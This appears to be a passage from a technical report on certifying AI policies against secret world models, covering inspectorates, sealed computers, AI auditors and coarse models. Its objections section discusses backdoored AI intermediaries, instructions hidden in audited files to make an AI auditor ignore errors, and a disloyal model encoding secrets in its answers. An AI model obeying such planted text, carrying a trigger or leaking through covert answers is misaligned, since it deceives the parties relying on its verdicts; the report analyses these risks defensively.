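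An intermediary doesn't have to be perfect to be better than disclosure. Showing the rival ten secrets like the obscure military site in the earlier calculation could cost the owner 900 units. If the institution has a 5 per cent chance of a breach that gives the rival everything, the expected cost is only 45. But if the chance is 5 per cent every year and the secrets keep their value for twenty years, the cost is

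$$900 \times (1 - 0.95^{20}) \approx 577.$$

### How inspectorates protect what they learn

Two international inspectorates already handle sensitive information from states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

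The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what the organisation learns. Inspectors may request only what their mandate requires, and they may not record unrelated things they happen to see. A host can point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Photographs and plans that inspectors need for only one site may stay locked up there. As far as possible, staff store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the site.

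Other rules control access within the organisation. States have the right to classify what they submit, and the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) links the level of protection to the classification. Employees see confidential information only if their work requires it, and the organisation must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears anyone to see information about that state's territory. The duty of silence continues after an employee leaves, but the individual secrecy agreements expire five years after departure. If someone leaks, the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity, but the organisation itself is not liable.

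The OPCW routinely gives its members each other's declarations, because they need these to judge whether everyone is complying. An intermediary that did the same with a world model would give the rival the secrets it was supposed to protect, so the model's owner would need it to follow stricter rules than the OPCW's.

The IAEA has similar duties under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens its access to a state's nuclear activities. According to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the IAEA must protect confidential information and arrange managed access when a state requests it. Managed access lets the host cover or close off unrelated secrets while inspectors answer their question.

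States can also refuse individual inspectors, as Iran did after an inspection of its underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors mistakenly took some pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's workplace at the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and maintained that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran called the incident a breach of its safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors involved. This veto protects a host from inspectors it suspects of spying, but a host could also use it to remove the most capable ones.

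### UN inspections in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in 1991 to verify the destruction of Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. As TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) recounts, UNSCOM had no intelligence section and asked member states for help. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and provided satellite photographs. The Iraqi units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors began using scanners from Israel to intercept their communications. In March 1998, American agents entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and hid automatic listening devices, which sent signals by satellite to the National Security Agency in Maryland.

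The United States therefore received everything and decided what to pass on. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that UNSCOM's leaders got the parts relevant to disarmament while Washington kept the rest. According to those reports, information obtained through UNSCOM's work helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. Officials conceded to TIME that the devices had recorded details of possible targets, but said they had helped only moderately. If they heard something interesting, one official asked, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman denied that the United States had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow the regime.

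UNSCOM had asked for that help, but in March 1999 the *Washington Post* described a separate operation that it had not requested. According to the report, which Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM's current and former heads denied knowing about this. The evidence is weaker than for the listening devices, because it came from unnamed officials and the White House would not comment directly.

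A UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. A certification body would find this advice hard to follow, because many of the people and computers able to check a powerful AI policy would come from the states with the leading AI companies, and some of those states would probably be the rivals.

### Crypto AG

Foreign intelligence services can exploit the reputation that makes neutral countries look like natural hosts for an intermediary. From 1970, American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines. It sold some customers machines with codes weak enough for its owners to break. Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* reports that the operation targeted more than 100 countries and allegedly continued until at least 2018.

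*Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that Swiss foreign intelligence learned in 1993 who owned the company and gathered technical details so that it could break the weak codes too. The federal police investigated the company's ownership in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without an answer. The intelligence service kept what it knew from the political leadership, and the first defence minister to learn of the operation was the one in office in 2019. A rival could therefore have received sincere but false assurances from Swiss ministers.

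The parallel between Crypto AG and certification is limited, because the company sold equipment and did not hold secrets for two opposing states. But an intermediary also depends on equipment that others supply. GPDel believes that the Swiss authorities never received weak machines from Crypto AG, and considers it important that the authorities could test the machines or influence their design. Both sides of a certification scheme would need the same right to examine the institution's computers and software.

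### Iran and the June 2025 strikes

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attack. Iran has accused the IAEA of helping its enemies. In June 2025, the Russian state news agency TASS carried a report by Iran's Fars news agency that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA passing confidential Iranian letters to Israeli intelligence. Fars also alleged that the IAEA had disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

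The material another Iranian outlet published was much less damning. According to Iran International, it included an alleged 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asked Rafael Grossi, now the agency's director general, for a meeting. Other pages appeared to be emails about panel discussions. Neither would show that the agency had handed over Iranian secrets.

In November 2025 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, claimed more specifically that the first site hit was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had information about its location, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*. Grossi called the accusations lies, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025), and said that the attacked sites were publicly well known, as was much of what happened inside them.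 In effect, the two men disagree about $p_i$, the probability that the attackers would have known about a site without the agency. If Grossi is right, it was close to 1, and the agency's records could have added little about the locations. Even if Eslami is right, Israel could have found the plant through its own spies.

Secrets had also leaked in the other direction. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, the IAEA told its members two weeks before the attacks that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi said this dated back a few years. Iran called the allegation slanderous, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*.

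An unproven accusation can end cooperation, since an institution can't prove that it never passed on a secret. The attacks alone gave Iran a reason to restrict access, so the accusations can't fully explain what followed. On 2 July 2025, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. By September 2026, inspectors had no access to sites and no information from Iran about its declared nuclear material, according to Kamiar's *IAEA says Iran blocking nuclear inspectors as Hormuz threats mount* (2026). Eslami repeated his charge in November, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The European Union, by contrast, had praised the agency's work as independent and impartial (*EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2025). A certification body needs the confidence of both sides, and praise from one side's friends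 may do little to win over the other.

### Why a world model is harder to guard

Inspectors collect facts about particular sites. A world model combines these facts with the links between them, so a thief could also use it to rank targets. The usual protections would work less well. A host can cover a machine unrelated to an inspection, but it can't withhold the site's power draw from a check that depends on it. Removing place names would help little, as the Soviet censors found in the Urals.

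The IAEA noticed that the Fordow pages were in Vienna and returned them. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the institution may never discover the theft, and a single copy might contain the whole model.

The owner also has to keep sending the institution updates. A stolen copy slowly goes out of date, but a spy who stays in the institution can read every new version.

### Ways to reduce the risk

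With split custody, no single office holds the whole model. The owner could divide each number into three random-looking pieces, such as the 61, 90 and 74 that stood for $L = 25$ in the secure computation example, and store each piece at an office in a different country. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each office independently, its chance of getting all three pieces is 0.1 per cent. But any one country could block the work by withholding its piece. A scheme that needs only two of the three pieces avoids this, but raises the chance of a breach to 2.8 per cent. The chance of a breach is also much higher if all three offices buy their computers from the same compromised supplier.

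Split custody protects the model in storage, but an ordinary verifier has to combine the pieces to check it. Secure multi-party computation would keep the pieces apart, but it would bring back the limits on speed. The owner could instead divide the model by subject, with one office for the grid and another for the armed forces. Each office could then check its own part, but neither would see a failure that spreads between the grid and the armed forces.

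Another safeguard is to employ staff from both sides. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear activities through a joint agency, as Hiroshima for Peace notes. Joint staff can watch each other for tampering, which makes a false verdict less likely. But if the rival's nationals can read the owner's model, the intermediary has failed at its main task. The rival's nationals could instead check the software and the seals on the computers while the owner's nationals handle the data. The rival would then have to trust that the data were true, and the owner would have to trust that the rival's engineers had not hidden a device in the hardware.

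The institution could also keep all the work in one building, with no network connection and searches at the door. This makes it harder to remove a whole model but does little to protect a single important number such as 25 MW, which anyone can remember. If the building is on the owner's territory, the owner could tamper with the equipment or expel the staff, while a neutral host could bug the building or let an ally do so. Updates must still come in and verdicts must still go out, and a spy could hide information in the equipment that carries the updates or in the timing of the verdicts.

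Deleting the model after each check gives a thief less time to steal it. The institution could keep only a cryptographic commitment to the model, so that both sides could later confirm which version it had used. If they then disputed a verdict, the owner would have to supply the model again and might refuse. Deletion also can't be proven, because another copy might exist, and it can destroy evidence of misconduct. Between 2011 and 2014, Swiss intelligence destroyed records of its dealings with foreign services that it was supposed to keep, and GPDel concluded that destroying them was not an effective way to protect sources. An institution that deletes models should therefore keep its records of who had access to them.

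## Sealed computers and AI models as intermediaries

Engineers can erase a computer's memory, but an inspector can't forget what they have seen. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford, consider this the main drawback of letting people examine secret data. A sealed computer could do the intermediary's job instead. In the power-grid example, it would work like this:

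1. The two sides agree on a short program that tests whether $L + x \le 30$, and both inspect its code.
2. The owner loads $L = 25$ and the rival loads $x = 5$, each encrypted so that only the sealed computer can read it.
3. The program confirms that $L$ matches the owner's earlier commitment and runs the test.
4. The computer outputs "pass" and erases everything else.

A sealed computer can run an ordinary verifier at close to full speed, as a neutral institution can, even when the policy and the model are both secret. But it can't send an engineer to check that the site really draws 25 MW, as an institution could. Both sides also have to trust a physical object that one of them may be able to open.

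### Trusted execution environments

Several companies sell processors with a trusted execution environment, a protected area for running sensitive programs. The processor encrypts this area's memory so that, in principle, even the computer's operator can't read the data. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia's leading AI chips offer this kind of protection under the name confidential computing.

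The processor uses attestation to give a distant user evidence that the protected area contains the right program. It computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the program as loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system in which the program also creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the signed statement includes the public key. The owner can check that the hash matches the program it inspected, then encrypt $L$ with the public key. Only the program in the protected area should be able to decrypt $L$.

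Attestation does not show that the program is correct. It would not have caught the flaws that Trail of Bits found in Google's verification software, for example, because a faulty program's fingerprint is as valid as any other. Attestation also becomes worthless if someone extracts the signing key, since they can then sign statements about programs that never ran in a protected area.

In 2025, researchers showed that protected servers could be attacked cheaply. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros that extracted sensitive data from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on newer machines with equipment costing less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel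 machines, which broke the guarantees of both SGX and TDX, its successor for whole virtual machines. They also extracted signing keys from a program protected by AMD's SEV-SNP on its Zen 5 server processors, and they passed Nvidia's attestation while running an unprotected workload by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

These attacks require physical access to the machine. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. That position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards, but in certification the party with physical access may be the adversary. An owner that holds the computer could forge a pass for a dangerous policy, while a rival that holds it could read $L$ and the rest of the model.

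Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out a software fix for its current processors. Some operators have responded by checking that a chip is in a secure location, or by accepting only chips from an approved list. Two rival states could do the same, but they would first have to agree on a location and on who guards it.

### A data centre under joint control

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. They designed it to check whether states follow agreed rules on developing and using AI, so applying it to world models extends their plan.

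Under one scheme, a state runs its AI in its own data centre, on hardware that both sides have inspected. Equipment there produces cryptographic commitments to the data and code, which the other side receives. The state later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, run the other side's secret tests, release only the results and then delete the data.

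To certify a policy, the owner would send its sealed world model and the rival would send the policy. The rival could also send its own private model, and the policy would then have to pass in both. None of this needs slow secure multi-party computation, because the computers in the building can work on unencrypted data.

Cameras and other sensors would monitor the hardware, making it hard to attach a device like the ones used in 2025. But Harack and colleagues point out that sensors can also leak information, since detailed measurements of a chip's power use can reveal the data it is processing, even when confidential computing is switched on. Cutting the building off from all networks would block many leaks, but the two sides need some signal from inside to know that nobody has tampered with the equipment. Harack and colleagues do not resolve this conflict.

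Normally nothing would enter or leave the building unless both sides agreed. If the host country tried to seize the building, each side might have the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without asking the other. The model's owner would lose little, since it keeps the original at home. But either side could also do this to block a verdict it expected to dislike, so the agreement would need a rule for repeating interrupted checks.

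Harack and colleagues suggest that if automated tests fail to settle a dispute, human assessors could examine selected data inside the building and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that observers can see from far away. To protect the most sensitive secrets, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

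They believe construction could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to some of the security problems. They think no civilian AI data centre can currently withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking capabilities. A neutral centre would be a particularly attractive target because it would hold several states' secrets.

### Three computers that check each other

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that rival states will never trust the same complex chip. Cankaya doubts that states will rely on commercial chip companies to resist foreign governments, or their own. Inspecting the chips may not help, because researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The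 change added no circuitry and was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

Cankaya's system is meant to check what a state's AI chips have been doing. Simple devices record the traffic on the data centre's network and send the checker only hashes, which act as commitments. The state keeps the readable data. The checker can later pick commitments at random, and the state must load the matching data into a secure evaluation environment, a sealed and guarded set of computers inside the state's own facility. The confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

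The environment contains at least three computers from different suppliers, running different software. The state trusts one of them, the checker trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The check has four steps:

1. The checker sends its choice of commitments through a one-way optical link.
2. Optical splitters copy every input to all the computers.
3. Each computer compares the data with the commitments, repeats the original calculation and tests whether it followed the rules.
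4. If the computers' results match, both sides receive the result. If they differ, nothing leaves except the fact that there was a fault.

If this scheme were applied to a world model, the rival's own computer would hold $L$ in readable form. That computer could not send $L$ out, because the owner would compare every outgoing message with the result from the owner's computer. The owner's equipment would also retransmit each message, which would remove anything hidden in its timing or in the light signal. The rival could confirm from a copy that the owner had not changed the message. Both sides would need to trust only simple parts that they can examine under a microscope, such as splitters, some of which are glass fibres fused together.

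The rival's computer can still leak information by producing a wrong result on purpose. Whether it does so in a given session gives the rival one bit. In binary, 25 is 11001, so a computer that failed in the first, second and fifth of five sessions would reveal $L$ exactly. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults. If they allow one fault in five sessions, only six patterns are possible, which carry at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits. This makes the leak smaller, but it could still add up over many sessions.

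The system examines random samples because a data centre may run millions of AI tasks a day. Like opening a model's entries at random, sampling catches widespread cheating but could easily miss a single false certificate. However, a state would issue far fewer certificates than it runs AI tasks, so the evaluation environment could repeat the check behind every important one. The rival could also ask for an old certificate to be re-examined there years later with better software.

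Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya lists basic open questions, including how to install and power the computers securely. The environment might fit into three server racks, which would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre. But it would need stricter protection, since even a few leaked bits could matter when the rival's computer is working directly on the secrets. Cankaya would replace the environment with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

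### AI models as go-betweens

A formal verifier needs a precisely stated problem, but some certification questions are hard to state precisely. For example, the owner may suspect that the rival has hidden a probe for military secrets inside a useful policy. The rival may want to check the owner's world model against its own confidential maintenance records. A language model could read the material inside a sealed computer and give both sides only a short answer.

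Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The participants agree on an AI model, a prompt and the permitted inputs and outputs. In the millionaires' puzzle, for instance, the model might accept two whole numbers and be able to answer only "first" or "second". The arrangement has three requirements:

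- **Statelessness.** The AI model retains nothing from one use to the next, so one participant's secrets can't turn up in a later answer.
- **Information-flow control.** Fixed rules govern which data enter and leave, and the participants can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
- **A trustworthy and capable model.** The AI model can do the task well enough and behaves as all the participants expect.

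Shumailov and colleagues imagine an ideal case in which an AI model is built directly into a chip. The participants X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, place it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to clear its memory. The only output is a number from 1 to 10. Existing trusted execution environments can approximate this, but they have the weaknesses already described.

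In one example, research groups submit their unpublished projects and learn only whether they are competing. In another, a landlord learns whether a tenant has badly damaged a property, while the recordings from the property's cameras stay private. In the example closest to certification, the AI model reads a business's code and examines its database, and a regulator learns only whether the business stores private data dangerously.

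Shumailov and colleagues do not expect this to replace cryptography for small, well-defined calculations. A cryptographic protocol is likely to need less computing power for these, and its security rests on mathematics. But it needs more computing power as the calculation grows, and someone must first write that calculation down exactly. An AI model can work from instructions in ordinary language, and the computing power it needs depends mainly on how much it has to read.

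They also tested whether an AI model could check that no two connected points in a graph had the same colour. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that is now long out of date, was right only 35 per cent of the time. It wrote correct code for the check more often than that. This suggests using ordinary programs for exact calculations even when an AI model is available.

#### An AI auditor for private code

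Rowstron of ARIA tested a more capable auditor in April 2026. One AI agent, acting for the checker, breaks a broad question into narrow ones. A second agent, the auditor, can search and read the owner's private files, but a filter blocks any answer other than true, false, unsure or error.

The test used 21 published computer science papers and treated their public code as private. When given the right paper, the system found that 18 of the codebases implemented it, two did so partly and one did not. When Rowstron substituted a wrong paper at random, the system found no match for any of the 21 codebases. Each audit with the right paper took between 20 and 85 minutes.

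The system was less reliable on three further questions, which required judgement: whether the code seemed complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should not have depended on the paper, but 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron swapped it. Rowstron also compared the system's original answers with those of a coding tool that had full access to the files, and 11 of 105 differed. In one case the auditing system had rated a codebase as complete, but the coding tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. A similar mistake about a world model could let the owner pass off an empty description of a power station as a finished one.

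Rowstron emulated the trusted execution environment and ran the AI model remotely, so the test measured the auditor's ability, not the security of the hardware. A state could not send its secrets to an outside AI company this way, so it would have to run the AI model inside the sealed computer, where until recently only much smaller models were practical.

### Objections to an AI intermediary

A developer could train an AI model to favour one side, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears in its input. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the participants have checked the model for known backdoors of this kind, and Cankaya lists finding backdoors as an open problem. The two sides could choose a model whose internal parameters are public, which both could study for as long as they liked. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that this would also let either side search offline for inputs that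 fool it. The two sides could also use several models from different developers and require all of them to approve a policy. A single model trained to favour one side could then block a safe policy but couldn't pass a dangerous one alone, though models with similar training might share the same weakness.

The owner could also manipulate an honest AI auditor by hiding instructions in the files it reads. For example, a comment in a world model's code might tell the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron thinks it is infeasible to keep such text out without making the audit worse, and relies on deterrence instead. The owner must commit to all its files before the audit begins, and both agents sign a record of everything the auditor reads. The checker can also ask the auditor whether it sees signs of manipulation.

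This may be enough for a company that could later have to produce the record in court. Rival states have no such court, and only the owner can decrypt the detailed record. A treaty could require the owner to open disputed records inside a jointly controlled data centre. Problems would still be discovered only after the certificate had been issued, which may be too late if the policy has already caused harm.

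Even short answers can leak secrets. With Rowstron's four possible answers, each reply can leak up to 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can leak up to 80. Rowstron points out that this is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. But at the earlier figure of about ten bits per site, one session could reveal the locations of eight secret sites. A disloyal AI model could also encode secrets in its answers to innocent questions. Rowstron suggests letting the owner approve each question in advance and making every answer take the same time. For certification, fixing the questions in the treaty and allowing only pass or fail as answers would be safer still.

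Even with all these precautions, nobody can prove that an AI model's judgement is right. Shumailov and colleagues accept that this is partly unavoidable, because a request in ordinary language may not correspond to any exact mathematical function. They suggest combining AI models with cryptography and conventional programs. Dalrymple's plan already divides the work in a suitable way, with an untrusted AI searching for a proof and a short program checking it. If both run inside the sealed computer, a disloyal or confused AI can't get a false proof accepted. But an AI trained to reject certain policies could still fail to find proofs for them, and those failures could leak information. The checker also can't help with informal questions, such as whether the maintenance records look genuine, so an AI model's answers to these should count as evidence, not proof.

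### Comparing proofs, sealed computers and AI models

| Method | Scale | What both sides must trust | What leaks if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Up to about 2 million states in the closest prototype, with few rules | The mathematics, the setup and the checking program | Nothing if someone forges a proof; possibly the hidden model if someone breaks the proof's secrecy |
| Sealed computer | Any model that an ordinary verifier can handle | The program, the hardware and its guards | Potentially every secret loaded into it |
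| AI model in a sealed computer | Also documents, code and other material that is hard to formalise | All of the above, and the AI model's ability and loyalty | Only what the permitted answers can carry if the seal holds; otherwise potentially every secret loaded into it |

The table leaves out the information leaked by correct verdicts, which is the same for all three methods if they answer the same questions. For a small model that must stay secret for decades, the owner has good reason to accept slower cryptographic proofs, because a breach of a sealed computer can expose the model in readable form. For a model of a whole country, only a sealed computer could run the check today, and no existing facility is secure enough to be trusted with it.

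Requiring both a cryptographic proof and a check in a sealed computer would protect the rival but weaken the owner's secrecy, as requiring two proofs would. The owner can limit the damage from a breach by loading only the parts of the model that affect the policy in question and removing any detail the check doesn't need.

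## Replacing sensitive detail with bounds

If a verifier needs less detail, the owner has less to hide. Coarse-graining replaces detail with ranges, averages or larger units. For example, the owner of the power grid could reveal only that the secret site never draws more than 26 MW, and then let anyone read the model and the certificate. This challenges premise 1 of the secrecy argument, that a verifier needs a detailed model.

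Averages are dangerous for this purpose. A site that draws 5 MW by day and 25 MW by night averages 15 MW. A verifier that used the average would approve an addition of 15 MW, which would bring the total load to 110 MW every night.

### When a coarse model is sound

A coarse model is sound if it allows everything that the detailed model allows. It may also allow things that can't happen, and these extra possibilities hide the truth. A policy that avoids disaster in every case the coarse model allows therefore also avoids it in every case the detailed model allows.

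In symbols, let $m$ be the detailed model and $\hat m$ the coarse one, and let $h$ take each detailed state to the coarse state that contains it. For a distribution $P$ over what happens next, $h(P)$ is the same distribution with coarse states in place of detailed ones. The coarse model is sound if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$h(P) \in \hat m(h(s), a) \quad \text{for every } P \in m(s,a).$$

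A coarse state can count as safe only if every detailed state it covers is safe, and the policy must receive the same observations in the coarse model as in the detailed one. Dalrymple and colleagues call a coarse model that meets these conditions a sound abstraction. Their definition also lets one detailed state match several coarse ones.

For an addition of 5 MW, the detailed grid model has one outcome, a load of 100 MW. A coarse model that only limits $L$ to at most 26 MW has 27 outcomes, from 75 to 101 MW. The coarse model is sound because these include the true outcome, but the policy fails because 101 MW is an overload. Under the same model, an addition of 4 MW gives loads from 74 to 100 MW and passes.

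Ranges can also hide probabilities. Suppose the owner's maintenance records put a transformer's chance of failing at 1 in 1,000 each month, and the owner publishes only that the chance is at most 1 in 100. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey methods for models of this kind. They describe the uncertainty as a game against an opponent, "nature", who picks the worst distribution in the set at each step. Adapted to safety, their method gives a lower bound on the probability that a policy $\pi$ stays safe for $n+1$ steps:

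$$\underline{V}_{n+1}(s) = \inf_{P \in \hat m(s,\pi(s))} \ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\underline{V}_n(s').$$

The calculation starts with $\underline{V}_0 = 1$ in safe states, and the value in unsafe states is always 0. For the transformer, the worst case within the bounds is a 1 in 100 chance of failure every month, so the guaranteed chance of a year without a failure is $0.99^{12}$, or about 89 per cent. The true chance is about 99 per cent. If the specification requires 95 per cent, the policy falls short because the owner kept the true failure rate secret.

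### Which specifications survive

If the approximation is sound, a property that must hold in every possible future, such as "the grid is never overloaded", holds in the real system whenever it holds in the approximate one. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) sets out this standard result.

If a specification requires only that something be possible, a policy that meets it in the coarse model may still fail it in the detailed one. Suppose the specification says there must be some way to restore power within a day of any blackout, and the owner publishes its stock of spare transformers as "between 0 and 3". The coarse model then includes futures in which a spare is available, so the policy passes even if the stock is really 0. As *Heuristics for Selecting Predicates for Partial Predicate Abstraction* (2018) shows, such properties carry over only from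 the detailed system to the coarse one. The parties could instead require that power return within a day in every case, but the owner would then have to publish a lower bound, such as "at least one spare".

Exceptions can cause a similar error. *TCTL Inevitability Analysis of Dense-time Systems* warns that a negation deep inside a formula can turn a cautious approximation into an unsafe one. For example, a rule might forbid the policy from disconnecting a hospital unless the grid is overloaded. If the coarse model records only that the grid may be overloaded, and the verifier treats this as an overload, it will accept disconnections that the rule forbids.

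Secrecy requirements can also be lost when bounds replace detail. An owner might want a certificate that the rival's AI system will not reveal military secrets through its visible behaviour. To check this, a verifier has to compare runs with different secrets, and a model that allows more behaviour can hide a difference between them. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from operating systems. In the abstract design, a program that sends a message to a full queue gets no reply. An implementation that reports "queue full" still matches this design by the usual test, but the sender can now tell what the receiver is doing. Sun and colleagues developed a stricter test that rules this out, and used it to find two such hidden channels in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for safety-critical operating systems.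 A certification scheme would need a similarly strict test for any secrecy specification.

### The price of vagueness

If the owner publishes that $L$ is at most $U$, the largest addition that passes is $30 - U$. Each megawatt of vagueness costs a megawatt of permitted action:

| Published bound | Largest addition that passes | Safe capacity lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 0 MW | 5 MW |
| 28 MW | 2 MW | 3 MW |
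| 26 MW | 4 MW | 1 MW |
| 25 MW | 5 MW | none |

If a site draws 25 MW, a bound of 25 MW permits everything that is safe, but it reveals the true load to a rival who expects the owner to publish the tightest bound it can. Publishing 26 MW instead doesn't help if the rival knows the owner always adds 1 MW. Rounding the bound up to a multiple of 5 MW hides more, just as certifying only multiples of 5 MW did. This rules out no safe capacity if the site draws 25 MW, but it rules out 4 MW if the site draws 26 MW, because the bound is then 30 MW.

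The owner should choose its bounds before it knows which policies it will want to certify, rather than start with a loose bound and tighten it as policies fail. Verification engineers routinely refine models in this second way. They check each counterexample from the coarse model against the detailed system and, if it can't really happen, add just enough detail to remove it, as described in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025). This keeps models small, but it is bad for secrecy because the rival sees every version. If a policy adding 5 MW fails under a bound of 30, the owner can see that the counterexample is false and lower the bound to 28, then to 26 and finally to 25, and each reduction gives the rival a tighter limit on the real figure.

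A vague limit does no harm where there is spare capacity. If a power line can carry 200 MW and no policy would put more than 100 MW on it, the owner can publish a limit of "at least 120 MW" and lose no capacity. The owner can also build the spare capacity it needs. A new 5 MW generator would let the equipment add its 5 MW under a bound of 30, because $70 + 30 + 5 = 105$. The generator's size follows from public figures, so it reveals nothing about $L$.

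The verifier's overestimate grows quickly when many bounds combine. If ten sites each have a bound 3 MW above their true draw, the verifier must allow for 30 MW that doesn't exist. A single bound on their total, 3 MW above the truth, adds only 3 MW and doesn't show how the load divides among the sites. Separate bounds also overestimate the total when facts depend on each other. If one unit moves between two bases and takes its 25 MW of demand with it, the verifier must allow for 50 MW. A joint bound removes the extra 25 MW, but the rival can then learn that the bases share a unit. Linked ranges can also slow down the verifier. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy can become NP-hard when the uncertainty in one state of a model depends on the uncertainty in another.

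### Contracts at the edge of a hidden part

The owner can leave the inside of a military base out of the model and promise only how the base behaves where it connects to the grid. Engineers call such a promise an assume-guarantee contract. They normally use these contracts to keep large designs manageable, and using them to keep secrets is an extension. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) represents a contract as a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is an assumption about the component's surroundings and $G$ is a guarantee about the component that holds whenever $A$ does. For the base, $A$ might be that the grid's voltage stays within normal limits, and $G$ that the base draws at most 26 MW.

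*Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets. An analysis based on the datasheets holds for the real system as long as each component meets its specifications. A verifier could therefore certify a policy without knowing what is inside the base, and the owner could replace all the equipment there without invalidating the certificate.

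The owner has to derive the guarantee from the hidden detail. Suppose the base has radars that draw up to 9 MW, workshops that draw up to 6 MW and cooling that draws up to 10 MW. Deleting these three from the model would leave nothing to limit $L$. The owner must first work out their combined limit, which is 25 MW, and can then round it up. Narter and colleagues automated this step for contracts about behaviour over time. They tested it on a car's emergency braking, where three components set a target speed, control the actual speed and predict the distance to an obstacle. The combined contract includes only the measured distance, the traffic warnings and the predicted distance, and omits the car's speed and driving mode. The method may produce a contract that is looser than necessary, but the contract never guarantees more than the components deliver.

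An exact description of the edge can still expose the interior. Engineers often simplify grid models by Kron reduction, which removes chosen points and keeps the electrical behaviour at the others unchanged. Wu and Dvorkin (2026), in *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics*, show how to reverse it in a small case. Four lines of strength 4, 10, 16 and 10 meet at a hidden point. (The strength measures how strongly the power flow responds to conditions at the line's ends.) The reduced model has a direct link between each pair of outer points, with strength

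$$k'_{ij} = \frac{k_i k_j}{k_1 + k_2 + k_3 + k_4}.$$

This gives six published numbers for four secrets (1, 1.6, 1, 4, 2.5 and 4). Anyone who knows that the lines meet at one point can solve for all four secrets exactly. If the reduced network has fewer links than the original, many originals could have produced it, and an attacker needs more information, such as measurements. A contract that gives loose bounds at the edge is safer than an exact equivalent, because many interiors satisfy it.

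The assumption in a contract can also be a secret. If the base keeps its promise "provided that no power cut lasts longer than four hours", a saboteur learns how long its batteries last.

The edge can also carry a live signal from the grid's operators that tells the new equipment how much capacity is free. If the policy never adds more load than that, it is safe for every $L$ from 0 to 30, so the certificate needs no bound tighter than 30 MW, and the equipment can still use the full 5 MW. The base must promise not to increase its draw faster than the equipment can switch off. This arrangement suits the owner's own AI system, but the rival's system could work out $L$ from the signal.

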